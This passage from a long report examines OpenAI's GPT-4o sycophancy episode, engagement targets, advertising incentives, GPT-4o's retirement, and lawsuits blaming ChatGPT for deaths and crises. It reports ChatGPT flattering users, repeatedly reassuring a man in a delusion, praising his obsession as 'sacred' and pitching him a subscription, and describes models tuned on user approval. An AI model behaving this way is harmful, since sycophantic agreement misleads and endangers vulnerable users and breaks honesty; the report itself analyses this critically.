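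Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison discusses, thought ChatGPT should take more care with advice about people's lives. But Fiesler also thought a sudden change, even one made for safety, could harm people who already rely on ChatGPT for such advice.

But if OpenAI had acted on a principle of adult choice, it would be hard to explain why it restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, since free users are just as capable of choosing. OpenAI also didn't always honor the choices it had restored. In September 2025, as Wu notes, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it limited choice in the conversations for which many people wanted GPT-4o.

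Naito argues that users' attachment to a model makes it harder to change later, even for safety. The events of August 2025 give this some support. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a default model trained to flatter less, but a week later it was offering GPT-4o again to all paying users. A company that expects users to protest may delay withdrawing a model it knows has problems.

### Was it a repair?

OpenAI's explanation is that it had moved too fast. Turley told Heath that not keeping GPT-4o available for a while was "a miss". When the company announced the model's final retirement, it wrote that some Plus and Pro users had needed more time to move important tasks to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth (OpenAI, 2026).

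This reading fits most of what happened. Altman and Turley both apologized for the suddenness and promised notice next time, and Altman said from the start that the model might not stay permanently. OpenAI already warned developers and business customers before removing a model, so it was extending an existing practice to ordinary subscribers. This response also caused the company little embarrassment, since it could admit to a bad rollout without admitting that GPT-5 was a worse product.

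This reading fits less well with the treatment of free users, who had lost GPT-4o just as abruptly and got no time to adjust. A transition period would also normally have an end date, and OpenAI set none. The most plausible account, which combines two of the readings, is that OpenAI wanted to repair an abrupt withdrawal and did so for the customers whose loss would have cost it money. Concern for people's choice may have played a part, but it explains fewer of the terms of GPT-4o's return.

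Altman's plan to watch usage had the same weakness as the return rates, which were reportedly higher for HH in April. If the users most attached to a flattering model came back every day, their visits would count as a reason to keep it.

Turley told Heath that ChatGPT's usage had risen since the release of GPT-5, even as its most vocal users protested, so there was little sign that the less flattering default had driven people away. But he gave no numbers, and a major launch attracts curious visitors, so usage in the first five days is weak evidence of how people would respond once the novelty had worn off.

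## Growth targets after GPT-5 and the final retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 Nick Turley said that ChatGPT's usage had risen since the launch of GPT-5. In October he declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees and wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He also said that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo of goals, including raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

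### What the October target asked for

If ChatGPT had 300 million daily users, OpenAI would have needed another 15 million for a 5% rise. It could attract new users or persuade existing ones to come back more often. With 800 million weekly users, 300 million a day means that the average weekly user opens ChatGPT on about 2.6 days a week. To reach the target without new users, each of them would have to open it on one extra day about every eight weeks, which a slightly more likable model could plausibly achieve.

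The word "safer" may be the reporters' rather than Turley's, so he may not have blamed the safety work itself. GPT-5 had also drawn complaints about its short replies and cold tone, and competition from Google was growing. According to the Wall Street Journal article that Low reposted, Google's Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store after Google released its Nano Banana image generator. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, notes that Gemini had 650 million monthly users by October.

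OpenAI had declared an earlier code orange in the spring, over the sycophancy crisis. Within about half a year, it declared another because users didn't like one of its models enough.

OpenAI continued its safety work while pursuing its growth goal. It updated GPT-5 on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, and later that month it published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania. None of the reporting suggests that OpenAI used its target for daily users as a training reward, but there is a risk that such a target influences the choice between finished models. If a team is two points short of its target in December and one candidate brings people back more often, the team has a strong reason to discount a tester who finds that candidate a little too sycophantic.

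### A warmer default and a choice of personalities

On 15 August 2025, eight days after launching GPT-5, OpenAI began making it warmer by adding small acknowledgments such as "Good question" and "Great start", according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. In the same note, OpenAI said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy over the first version of GPT-5, and defined sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". This definition is narrower than the rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, which also forbids changing a position just to agree with the user. It also poorly describes the most persuasive flattery, which feels sincere.

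The larger change came on 12 November with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes the fast version, GPT-5.1 Instant, as "warmer by default and more conversational", and says users wanted an AI that was enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. In one of its comparisons of old and new answers, a user who spilled coffee before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answers that most people probably didn't, explains that people overestimate how much others notice, and suggests keeping a stain remover at work. GPT-5.1 Thinking answers "no, they didn't" and adds that anyone who noticed "probably respected that you powered through".

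OpenAI presented the second answer as an improvement. It is kinder, and it does no harm when the subject is a coffee stain. But the model had no information about the people in that meeting, and it stated as certain what was only probable, then attributed a compliment to them. The same behavior would be fully sycophantic in a conversation about a marriage or a lawsuit.

OpenAI also gave users more control over tone. GPT-5 had launched with four optional personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI renamed Listener "Friendly" and Robot "Efficient", and added "Professional", "Candid" and "Quirky". In December it introduced separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. It dropped the Nerdy style in March 2026. Fidji Simo, the head of applications, told users that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs", VentureBeat reports. OpenAI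 had made almost the same argument in its first statement on the April 2025 rollback.

Tone settings help people who want blunt criticism and know where to find the option, but they protect everyone else less. When ChatGPT had a menu of models, the vast majority of users never left the default, and there is little reason to expect more of them to adjust a tone setting. Those who do may choose flattery, as just over half of participants did when Ibrahim and colleagues let them pick among three models. Simo said that the options change the style of an answer but not the model's capabilities. That is harder to guarantee for criticism than for arithmetic, since a model told to be friendly may not mention that a restaurant plan has no sales forecast. The GPT-5.1 announcement gives no sycophancy scores for the personalities.

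### The code red memo

On Monday 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Altman escalated to a "code red". In a memo, he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The Journal reported that he wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, played down the declaration at a conference the following week. According to Fortune (2025), he called a code red a common business practice and "a way of forcing company focus".

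According to the memo, OpenAI's first priority for improving ChatGPT was better model performance through "better use of user signals". Altman gave the example that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". He also wanted more personalization, which relies on ChatGPT's memory.

The Journal connected this instruction to GPT-4o, whose training on side-by-side choices had brought a "wow" bump in daily use. One person who worked on the model contrasted that bump with a small, statistically significant one. In the earlier example of a test with 100,000 users in each group, a difference of less than half a percentage point would be significant, so the remark implies an increase well above that, but it is one anonymous person's impression and has no number attached. GPT-4o was also fast, free and able to handle images and speech, and the Journal does not say how OpenAI separated the effect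 of user signals from the appeal of its other features.

Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, took the memo to mean that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even if that made its models more sycophantic, a stronger claim than the quoted passages support. According to the Journal, Altman believed that OpenAI had mitigated the worst effects of the method and could now have its benefits. A model can also learn useful things from user signals, such as that people give up on an answer when the key fact is in the sixth paragraph.

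His choice of LM Arena as a yardstick is more worrying. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters in its public comparisons preferred the more validating answer most strongly when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. A company that aims for the top of that ranking will be rewarded for agreeing with users in those conversations, unless it corrects for the bias. The call for personalization carries a similar risk, since several experiments found that models agree more readily with users when given information about them. OpenAI has since expanded ChatGPT's memory several times, and in June 2026 it doubled the capacity for subscribers. Its release notes for these updates do not mention any effect on how readily ChatGPT agrees with users.

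Altman asked for better use of user signals, and the Journal's sources said that training on those signals had raised daily active users. This is the clearest reported link between such training and daily use, but it does not show that OpenAI directly rewarded its models for bringing people back.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. Some employees had asked for more time to improve it, but executives overruled them, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. Executives told reporters that the model was not a response to Gemini 3, because OpenAI had worked on it for many months, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Both accounts can be true, since competition can speed up the release of a model already in development. There is no report that the employees who wanted more time objected to flattery, as there was with HH in April.

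### Tone and sycophancy in later releases

Despite this pressure, OpenAI's fast, everyday models did not become steadily more ingratiating with each release, according to the company's own descriptions.

| Date | Release | OpenAI's description of its manner |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Keeps the warmer tone of GPT-5.1 |
| 22 January 2026 | New system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, better at adapting its tone |
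| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant update | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and less moralizing |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More direct, with fewer needless questions and emojis |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant update | More natural in everyday conversation |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant update | Adapts better when users push back |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 | More focused answers |
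| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 | No comment on warmth |

OpenAI promoted ChatGPT's warmth from November to January, then began to tone it down. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that Altman called the February update "not a huge change". In March, OpenAI admitted that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe" and promised to cut phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." Four months earlier, it had showcased GPT-5.1 using a similar phrase to console the person with the coffee stain.

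The release notes do not use the word "sycophancy" again after the August 2025 entry, at least through October 2026. OpenAI wrote about tone mostly in terms of what annoys people, which leaves out the agreement they enjoy. That omission matters for the June 2026 update, in which OpenAI said the model should adapt instead of repeating its original approach when users add constraints, clarify what they mean or push back. The model should adapt if someone explains that the dinner guests are vegetarian, but it should repeat itself if someone insists that they can safely double the dose of a medicine. OpenAI did not say how the model tells these cases apart or whether it had tested for the model backing down when it shouldn't.

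OpenAI also removed much of the router that had made GPT-5 unpopular at launch. In December 2025 it stopped automatically moving free users' harder questions to the reasoning model, and in September 2026 it did the same for Plus and Pro subscribers. It kept automatic switching for safety.

### Advertising

In the code red memo, Altman also postponed OpenAI's plans for advertising to make people like the product more, a choice that greed alone doesn't easily explain. The company was already testing several kinds of ads, including some related to online shopping, according to a report by The Information summarized in Reuters' *OpenAI to improve ChatGPT and delay initiatives like advertising, report says* (2025). OpenAI also needed money. It had signed up to $1.4 trillion in commitments for data centers and chips, and Goldman writes that it was counting on raising another $100 billion.

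In the longer run, popularity and revenue are hard to separate. Ads bring in little if users leave for Gemini, and investors value OpenAI partly for the size of its audience. OpenAI also delayed ads only briefly. On 9 February 2026, ten weeks after the memo, it began testing them in the United States for adults on the Free and Go plans. It extended them to Australia, New Zealand and Canada in April and to the United Kingdom in June. The more expensive plans have no ads.

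Ads weaken one of OpenAI's best defenses, Turley's argument that it gained nothing from longer conversations. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 extra messages from a free user cost OpenAI one cent. Without ads, the company loses that cent. If it shows two ads during those messages and earns a cent from each, it makes a one-cent profit. OpenAI has not published the real amounts, but ads give extra conversation a value it didn't have before. For Plus and Pro subscribers, Turley's argument still holds.

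During its US test of ads, OpenAI kept them out of conversations about health, mental health and politics, so a long conversation with a person in despair earned it no ad revenue directly. It also promised that advertising would not influence answers. That promise addresses the fear that a company could buy a recommendation, but even if OpenAI keeps it, ads still give OpenAI an incentive to keep people talking. For example, a man who discusses his restaurant plan every morning can be shown ads because the topic isn't sensitive, and flattery that brings him back gives OpenAI more chances to show them.

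So far there is little sign that OpenAI has acted on this incentive. In March 2026, five weeks after the ads appeared, it reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe", which are meant to get the user to send another message. In August it announced unlimited text chats for Free and Go users. Ads would help pay for that, but OpenAI moved the same users to GPT-5.6 Luna at the same time and did not cite advertising as a reason.

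### The targets OpenAI missed

OpenAI has not said whether it reached the 5% goal. It missed a bigger goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The same reporting found that OpenAI fell short of several monthly sales targets in 2026 as its rival Anthropic gained business from programmers and companies, and that it struggled with subscribers canceling. About seven months after the deadline for the user goal, ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, according to The Information.

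Growth had slowed. ChatGPT added 200 million weekly users in the four months to August 2025, but after reaching 800 million in late November, it took about eight months to add nearly 200 million more. Stronger competitors and a shrinking pool of people who had never tried ChatGPT explain the slowdown at least as well as GPT-5 being less flattering, since the slowdown continued after OpenAI had made its models warmer.

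### The end of GPT-4o in ChatGPT

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It gave two reasons for the timing. First, it had used feedback from GPT-4o's supporters to improve the personality and creative abilities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users could now adjust warmth and enthusiasm themselves. Second, nearly everyone had moved to other models, "with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT‑4o each day". OpenAI also said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people use. In the announcement, it acknowledged that some users would be frustrated but did not mention sycophancy or any harm to users.

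GPT-4o's admirers did not accept the replacements. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they found GPT-5.2 colder, partly because of added guardrails that discourage close relationships with the chatbot. One wrote about hearing a model say "I love you": "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it." When Altman appeared live on the TBPN podcast a week before the deadline, a host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman didn't discuss the retirement directly, but said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more" and no longer an abstract concept.

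Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve as they would for a friend, because they were losing a support system. She also thought that socially isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot. Both points are reasons to withdraw the model gradually, though they don't settle whether OpenAI should have kept it.

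In August 2025 Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement of GPT-4o, but users got 15 days. GPT-5, which few people missed, got three months. In May 2026 OpenAI announced the retirement of two other old models, with 90 days' notice for o3 and about 30 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4o had the most attached users of these four models and got the shortest notice. OpenAI may have feared that a longer notice period would give the protest time to grow, as it had in August, though it has not said so. Supporters of the decision could reply that users had already had six months since the first removal, but OpenAI had set no end date during that time.

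Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-4o for longer, until 3 April, inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular task. The model also remained in the API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, a help page updated after GPT-5.1 was retired in March, still said that the retired models would remain available there and that OpenAI would give advance notice of any change. It is unclear whether developers can still use GPT-4o in late 2026.

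Some users built their own chat programs on top of the API to keep talking to GPT-4o. This takes technical skill, and the result may not feel the same, since ChatGPT adds a system prompt and memories to every conversation. The model still runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company can switch it off.

### How many people is 0.1%?

OpenAI gave no headcount and did not say whether the 0.1% referred to daily or weekly users, although the number of people differs eightfold between the two.

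| Assumed total | Number of users | 0.1% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users, as Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Daily users, if there were 300 million | 300 million | 300,000 |
| Weekly users in late 2025 | 800 million | 800,000 |

OpenAI wrote about people choosing the model "each day", so it more likely meant a share of daily users. But 100 million is probably too low a total, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that hundreds of millions of people a day were using ChatGPT as early as the spring of 2025. A few hundred thousand is therefore a better guess for the number who chose the model than either extreme.

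The 0.1% figure understates how many people wanted GPT-4o because the total includes free users, who had not been able to choose the model since August. If one in 20 of ChatGPT's daily users paid for a plan that included GPT-4o, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had a choice. The true share of paying users may be different, but excluding free users would still raise the percentage. Even subscribers had to pick GPT-4o from a menu, while GPT-5.2 appeared by default.

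A daily figure also undercounts occasional users. If 700,000 people each used GPT-4o once a week, spread evenly across the week, the figure for any one day would include only 100,000 of them.

The correction has limits, because many free users had never noticed which model they were using and would not have looked for an old one. Even 2% of eligible users is a small minority, and some former supporters had presumably found that GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 suited them. The figure is good evidence that few people still used GPT-4o every day under OpenAI's conditions, but it is little help in estimating how many would have used it if everyone could.

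### Does revenue always win?

By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, everyone still using it there was a paying customer, and many were intensely loyal. OpenAI removed it over their protests. This contradicts the simplest form of the claim, sometimes made by critics, that OpenAI will keep any model people pay for, however harmful.

But OpenAI gave up very little money by retiring GPT-4o. If 100,000 to 800,000 people had canceled $20 monthly subscriptions, it would have lost $2 million to $16 million a month. OpenAI had expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT in 2025, or about $830 million a month, so even the largest loss would have been about 2% of that revenue. Most users would not have canceled, and OpenAI no longer had to reserve chips for an old model. The lawsuits over GPT-4o gave it another financial reason to retire the model.

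OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, when it did not know how many subscribers might leave, and retired it after seeing that few still used it every day. Either a company that cared only about revenue or one that wanted to give its customers time to adjust could have made both decisions.

The retirement of other models makes it even harder to see GPT-4o's retirement as a sacrifice for users' safety. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day, and later cited limited usage when it announced the end of o3 and GPT-4.5. None of these models had GPT-4o's reputation for flattery. Low usage was enough reason to retire them, and it would probably have been enough for GPT-4o even without the flattery.

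## Lawsuits and state investigations into engagement design

Ten days before OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, a San Francisco judge brought together twelve lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for deaths and mental health crises. By the end of October 2026, ten states had also sued OpenAI. Many of the plaintiffs argue that the company built a chatbot to keep people talking and then sold it as safe. Most of their claims about OpenAI's motives are still unproven. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found that ChatGPT's design injured anyone or that OpenAI's marketing deceived the public.

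### When a chatbot counts as a defective product

American law generally makes a manufacturer strictly liable for injuries caused by a defective product, which means that the injured person does not have to prove the company was careless. The rule generally does not cover services, so technology companies prefer to call what they sell a service, as Futurism explains. The plaintiffs therefore argue that ChatGPT is a product and that its flattery is a design defect.

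An earlier case helps the plaintiffs. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in 2024 over her son's death, and a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the judge also rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project concluded that the model behind a chatbot is legally a product. But the ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and courts in other states need not follow it.

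A plaintiff who claims a design defect has to identify a design choice. If the complaint is that ChatGPT agreed with everything, the lawyers must trace that behavior to something OpenAI decided, such as rewarding thumbs-up clicks or having ChatGPT recall earlier conversations. They must also prove causation. In California, the design must be a substantial factor in causing the injury, though it need not be the only cause.

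Claims of negligence or failure to warn also depend on what the company knew or should have known about the risk. Many states require plaintiffs to prove that a safer design was feasible. California's rules are easier on plaintiffs. Once they show that the design caused harm, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, and the jury considers whether a safer alternative existed.

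State attorneys general mostly rely on consumer protection laws. They have to show that OpenAI's claims were likely to mislead people, but they generally don't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular person's injury.

### From the Raine suit to a coordinated proceeding

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Fortune, they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement and session length ahead of his safety. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the trial would be about whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous version to market to win the AI race.

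The allegation about session length goes beyond the public evidence, which is about whether people came back to ChatGPT. There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI trained or chose a model to make conversations longer.

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California. Four concern deaths, and three come from people who survived a crisis. In a court petition, the lawyers blamed persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy", a push for more messages, and round-the-clock availability. Sycophancy is probably the strongest of these points, because OpenAI's Model Spec forbade it. Constant availability is much weaker on its own, since almost any website has it.

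One of the seven plaintiffs is Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whom ChatGPT convinced he had made a dangerous mathematical discovery. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, he spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT in 21 days. He asked it more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time it reassured him. When he wrote that he was obsessed from waking to sleeping, ChatGPT replied that this was obsession "in its purest and most sacred form". Within a week of his first questions about his theories, it had also recommended a paid subscription, which he bought.

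The messages that Brooks's lawyers reproduce, some with the date and time, are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote but much weaker evidence of why it wrote it. The lawyers attribute the replies to deliberate design, but a model that nobody trained to sell can still produce a sales pitch because it fits the conversation.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate twelve suits so that a single judge could manage their evidence and motions. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), groups them under the number 5431. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her. Murphy did not rule on the merits of any claim. He paused the cases, including challenges to the complaints, until a coordinating judge took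 over.

Lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 and expect them to join the proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). No trial date appears to have been announced by early December.

Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and his estate has also sued OpenAI in a related but separate federal case. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the suit or pause it in favor of the state proceeding, and he refused in April 2026. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that failure to warn depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. By that reasoning, general evidence that OpenAI knew ChatGPT flattered people may not be enough, and each plaintiff may need evidence about the particular danger.

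### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said a full reading of his chats showed that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

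The number of times ChatGPT recommended a crisis line is relevant to causation, but it means little without the surrounding conversation, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and deepen someone's isolation in the next. An earlier illness makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor, but does not rule it out. OpenAI argued that the family had quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading.

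The company also argued that Adam broke its terms of use by getting around its safety measures. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes Edelson's reply that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The company's defense is more persuasive if a user had to work hard to defeat a safeguard than if the safeguard failed in ordinary conversation.

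OpenAI also invoked Section 230 in the Raine suit, a defense relevant to many of the cases, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. This 1996 federal law protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. It seems a poor fit for a chatbot, because OpenAI's own model writes the replies. Even social networks, which carry other people's posts, have had trouble using it against claims about addictive design. A California judge sent three such cases toward trial in November 2025, as Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*.

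OpenAI has argued in lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known what the gunman planned. The parties also dispute whether the First Amendment protects the company. These cases are mainly about whether OpenAI should have foreseen an attack on others, so they may reveal little about engagement.

### Which GPT-4o did each person use?

The withdrawn April update, HH, was live for only about five days, from 24 to 29 April 2025. Few of the injuries in these lawsuits can be linked to that period. The table assumes that each person used the standard GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

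| Person | Relevant dates | Likely version | Could HH have contributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Lines | Crisis in February and March 2025, suicide attempt on 28 March | The January 2025 version, perhaps GG at the very end | No |
| Adam Raine | Used ChatGPT from September 2024, died on 11 April 2025 | Several, the last of them GG | No |
| Allan Brooks | Delusions in May 2025 | GG, after the rollback | Almost certainly not |
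| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Died in August 2025 | GG for most of his last months | Only if he used ChatGPT in late April |

Adam Raine died 13 days before OpenAI released HH, the April update it later rolled back. Lines, a Californian who sued later, attempted suicide almost four weeks before the release. The rollback therefore cannot show what caused either event. Lines's lawyers blame the updates of November 2024 and January 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI wrote that about the April update.

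HH accounts for very little of longer-term users' time with ChatGPT. Someone who talked to ChatGPT every day from the start of February to the end of July 2025 would have encountered HH on about 5 of 181 days, or less than 3%. Those days could still matter if they included a turning point, but the person's lawyers would have to find it in the chats.

The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in the petition for coordination that the first eight cases involved "the same version of that product". All eight concern GPT-4o, but OpenAI changed the model several times under that name, so a defect in one version may not be present in another. Raine's last conversations probably involved GG, as Brooks's did, but most of his months of use came before GG existed.

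The dates also weaken the best-documented part of the engagement theory. OpenAI described its reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as new in the April update. If so, it did not shape the replies that Lines, Raine or Brooks received. Their lawyers would need evidence about earlier versions to blame those replies on training for user approval. The Wall Street Journal's account of side-by-side choices and OpenAI's first statement about the rollback provide some. The dates also limit the evidence about the reported role of return rates, because the Times's account concerns the choice of HH, and it is not publicly known how OpenAI chose the January version or GG.

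### What OpenAI knew at the time

The rollback is more useful to the plaintiffs as evidence of what OpenAI knew. OpenAI publicly described the dangers of sycophancy on 2 May 2025, the same month Brooks had the conversations about his discovery. His lawyers can argue that OpenAI knew about the danger and had still restored GG, which Altman had already called too sycophantic. They write that the "purported rollback" did not stop what happened to him, which is plausible because GG was probably still the default.

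OpenAI could reply that if it had also withdrawn GG, users would have lost its technical improvements. A jury would then have to decide whether those improvements justified the remaining flattery, or whether the company should at least have warned users about it.

It is harder to show what OpenAI knew before Raine's death. Altman received strange emails from users in March 2025, but their value as evidence depends heavily on what they said and how he responded. An email describing a wonderful conversation would not have alerted him to the same risk as one from a frightened relative. The staff warning before HH's launch is striking evidence, but it concerns the version that can explain the fewest injuries. The warning would help other plaintiffs more if the same staff had also complained about earlier versions.

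Brooks's case also hints at a safer alternative. When he described his discovery to Google's Gemini, it put the chance that the claims were true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". The comparison was not fair, however, because Gemini was answering a fresh summary, while ChatGPT had spent weeks building on the idea. GPT-5's lower sycophancy scores are better evidence that OpenAI could reduce flattery, although the company would say that in early 2025 it did not yet know how.

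### Florida and the 42-state subpoena

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and also called ChatGPT a public nuisance. Much of the case concerns safety claims, data collection and children. The allegations about engagement in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) focus on ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI promised that memory would make ChatGPT "more helpful as you chat", but the state alleges that it reinforced whatever people shared and drew them "further and further into engagement".

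The state also alleges that Altman personally chose which features went into ChatGPT. It makes all its allegations, except those about OpenAI's public statements, "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. The marketing claim is well documented because the advertisements are public, but the claim about Altman's role needs internal records or testimony to support it.

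On 12 June, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sent OpenAI a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), it demands records on advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and model sycophancy. A subpoena is not an accusation that the company broke the law. This one covers both issues in the dispute over HH: how much the model flattered people and how closely OpenAI tracked whether they came back.

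OpenAI said it took the states' concerns seriously and would "engage constructively". It also pointed to its safeguards for minors and people in distress, its age-estimation system and its parental controls, according to Ynet's *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. These measures are relevant to whether ChatGPT is safe now, but OpenAI introduced several of them after the injuries described in the early lawsuits.

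### The October lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the suits share lawyers and long passages of text, so they are not independent investigations that reached the same conclusion. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite sycophancy and simulated emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

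Arizona alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and encourage prolonged use, including by minors, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October, alleging that the chatbot is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

The dates of the GPT-4o versions are less of an obstacle for the states than for the families. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while knowing that it was not, the claim could be deceptive whichever version a teenager used. But the states sued after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so they will probably need evidence about newer models to obtain an order that changes the product. Without published sycophancy scores for those models, OpenAI also has less public evidence that the problem has stayed small.

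### Records that could settle the disputed facts

Before a trial, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. The lawyers in the first eight California cases expected to question at least 20 people from the companies involved. Much of the evidence they need probably exists, since OpenAI runs A/B tests, tracks return rates and discusses launches in writing.

| Disputed question | Public evidence so far | Records that could answer it |
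|---|---|---|
| Did return rates help decide which GPT-4o versions launched? | Four employees' accounts, about HH only | A/B test results and launch memos for every version |
| Did user approval shape versions before April 2025? | Anonymous sources and a brief statement by OpenAI | Training data, rewards and their weights |
| Did OpenAI want longer conversations? | The plaintiffs say yes, OpenAI says no | Team goals, internal dashboards and product proposals |
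| When did OpenAI learn that flattery could endanger people? | Reports of emails to Altman and a Slack channel | The messages themselves, user complaints and safety reviews |
| Which version wrote a particular reply? | Release dates | Server logs that name the model behind each message |
| Would another version have answered differently? | No direct comparison | Saved copies of the models |

The launch memos would be the most direct evidence of commercial motive. If staff recommended GG in a memo because it led more users to return the next day, and dismissed a warning about flattery, the memo would extend the reported pattern beyond HH. A memo recommending GG for its coding, with no such warning, would support OpenAI. A dashboard alone would be weaker evidence, because a company can track a metric without basing decisions on it.

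With saved copies of the models, experts could take one of Brooks's conversations up to the moment he asked whether he sounded delusional, give it 100 times each to the January version, GG, HH and GPT-5, and count how often each reassured him. They would also have to restore his saved ChatGPT memories and the system prompt used at the time. If GG reassured him 80 times and the January version 30 times, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI's changes had made the dangerous reply more likely. If every version reassured him about 80 times, the cause would more likely be something they shared, such as memory or the length of the conversation.

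Even a clear result would show only how a design changed the model's words. To determine whether those words changed what a person did, a court would need the full chats, medical records and testimony from people who knew that person.

Courts can force disclosure quickly. In April 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to give a stalking victim's lawyers her ex-boyfriend's chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI is likely to resist more strongly when plaintiffs ask for training methods and launch memos, which it can call trade secrets. A judge may let the lawyers read such documents without making them public, and if OpenAI settles before trial, the public may never see them.
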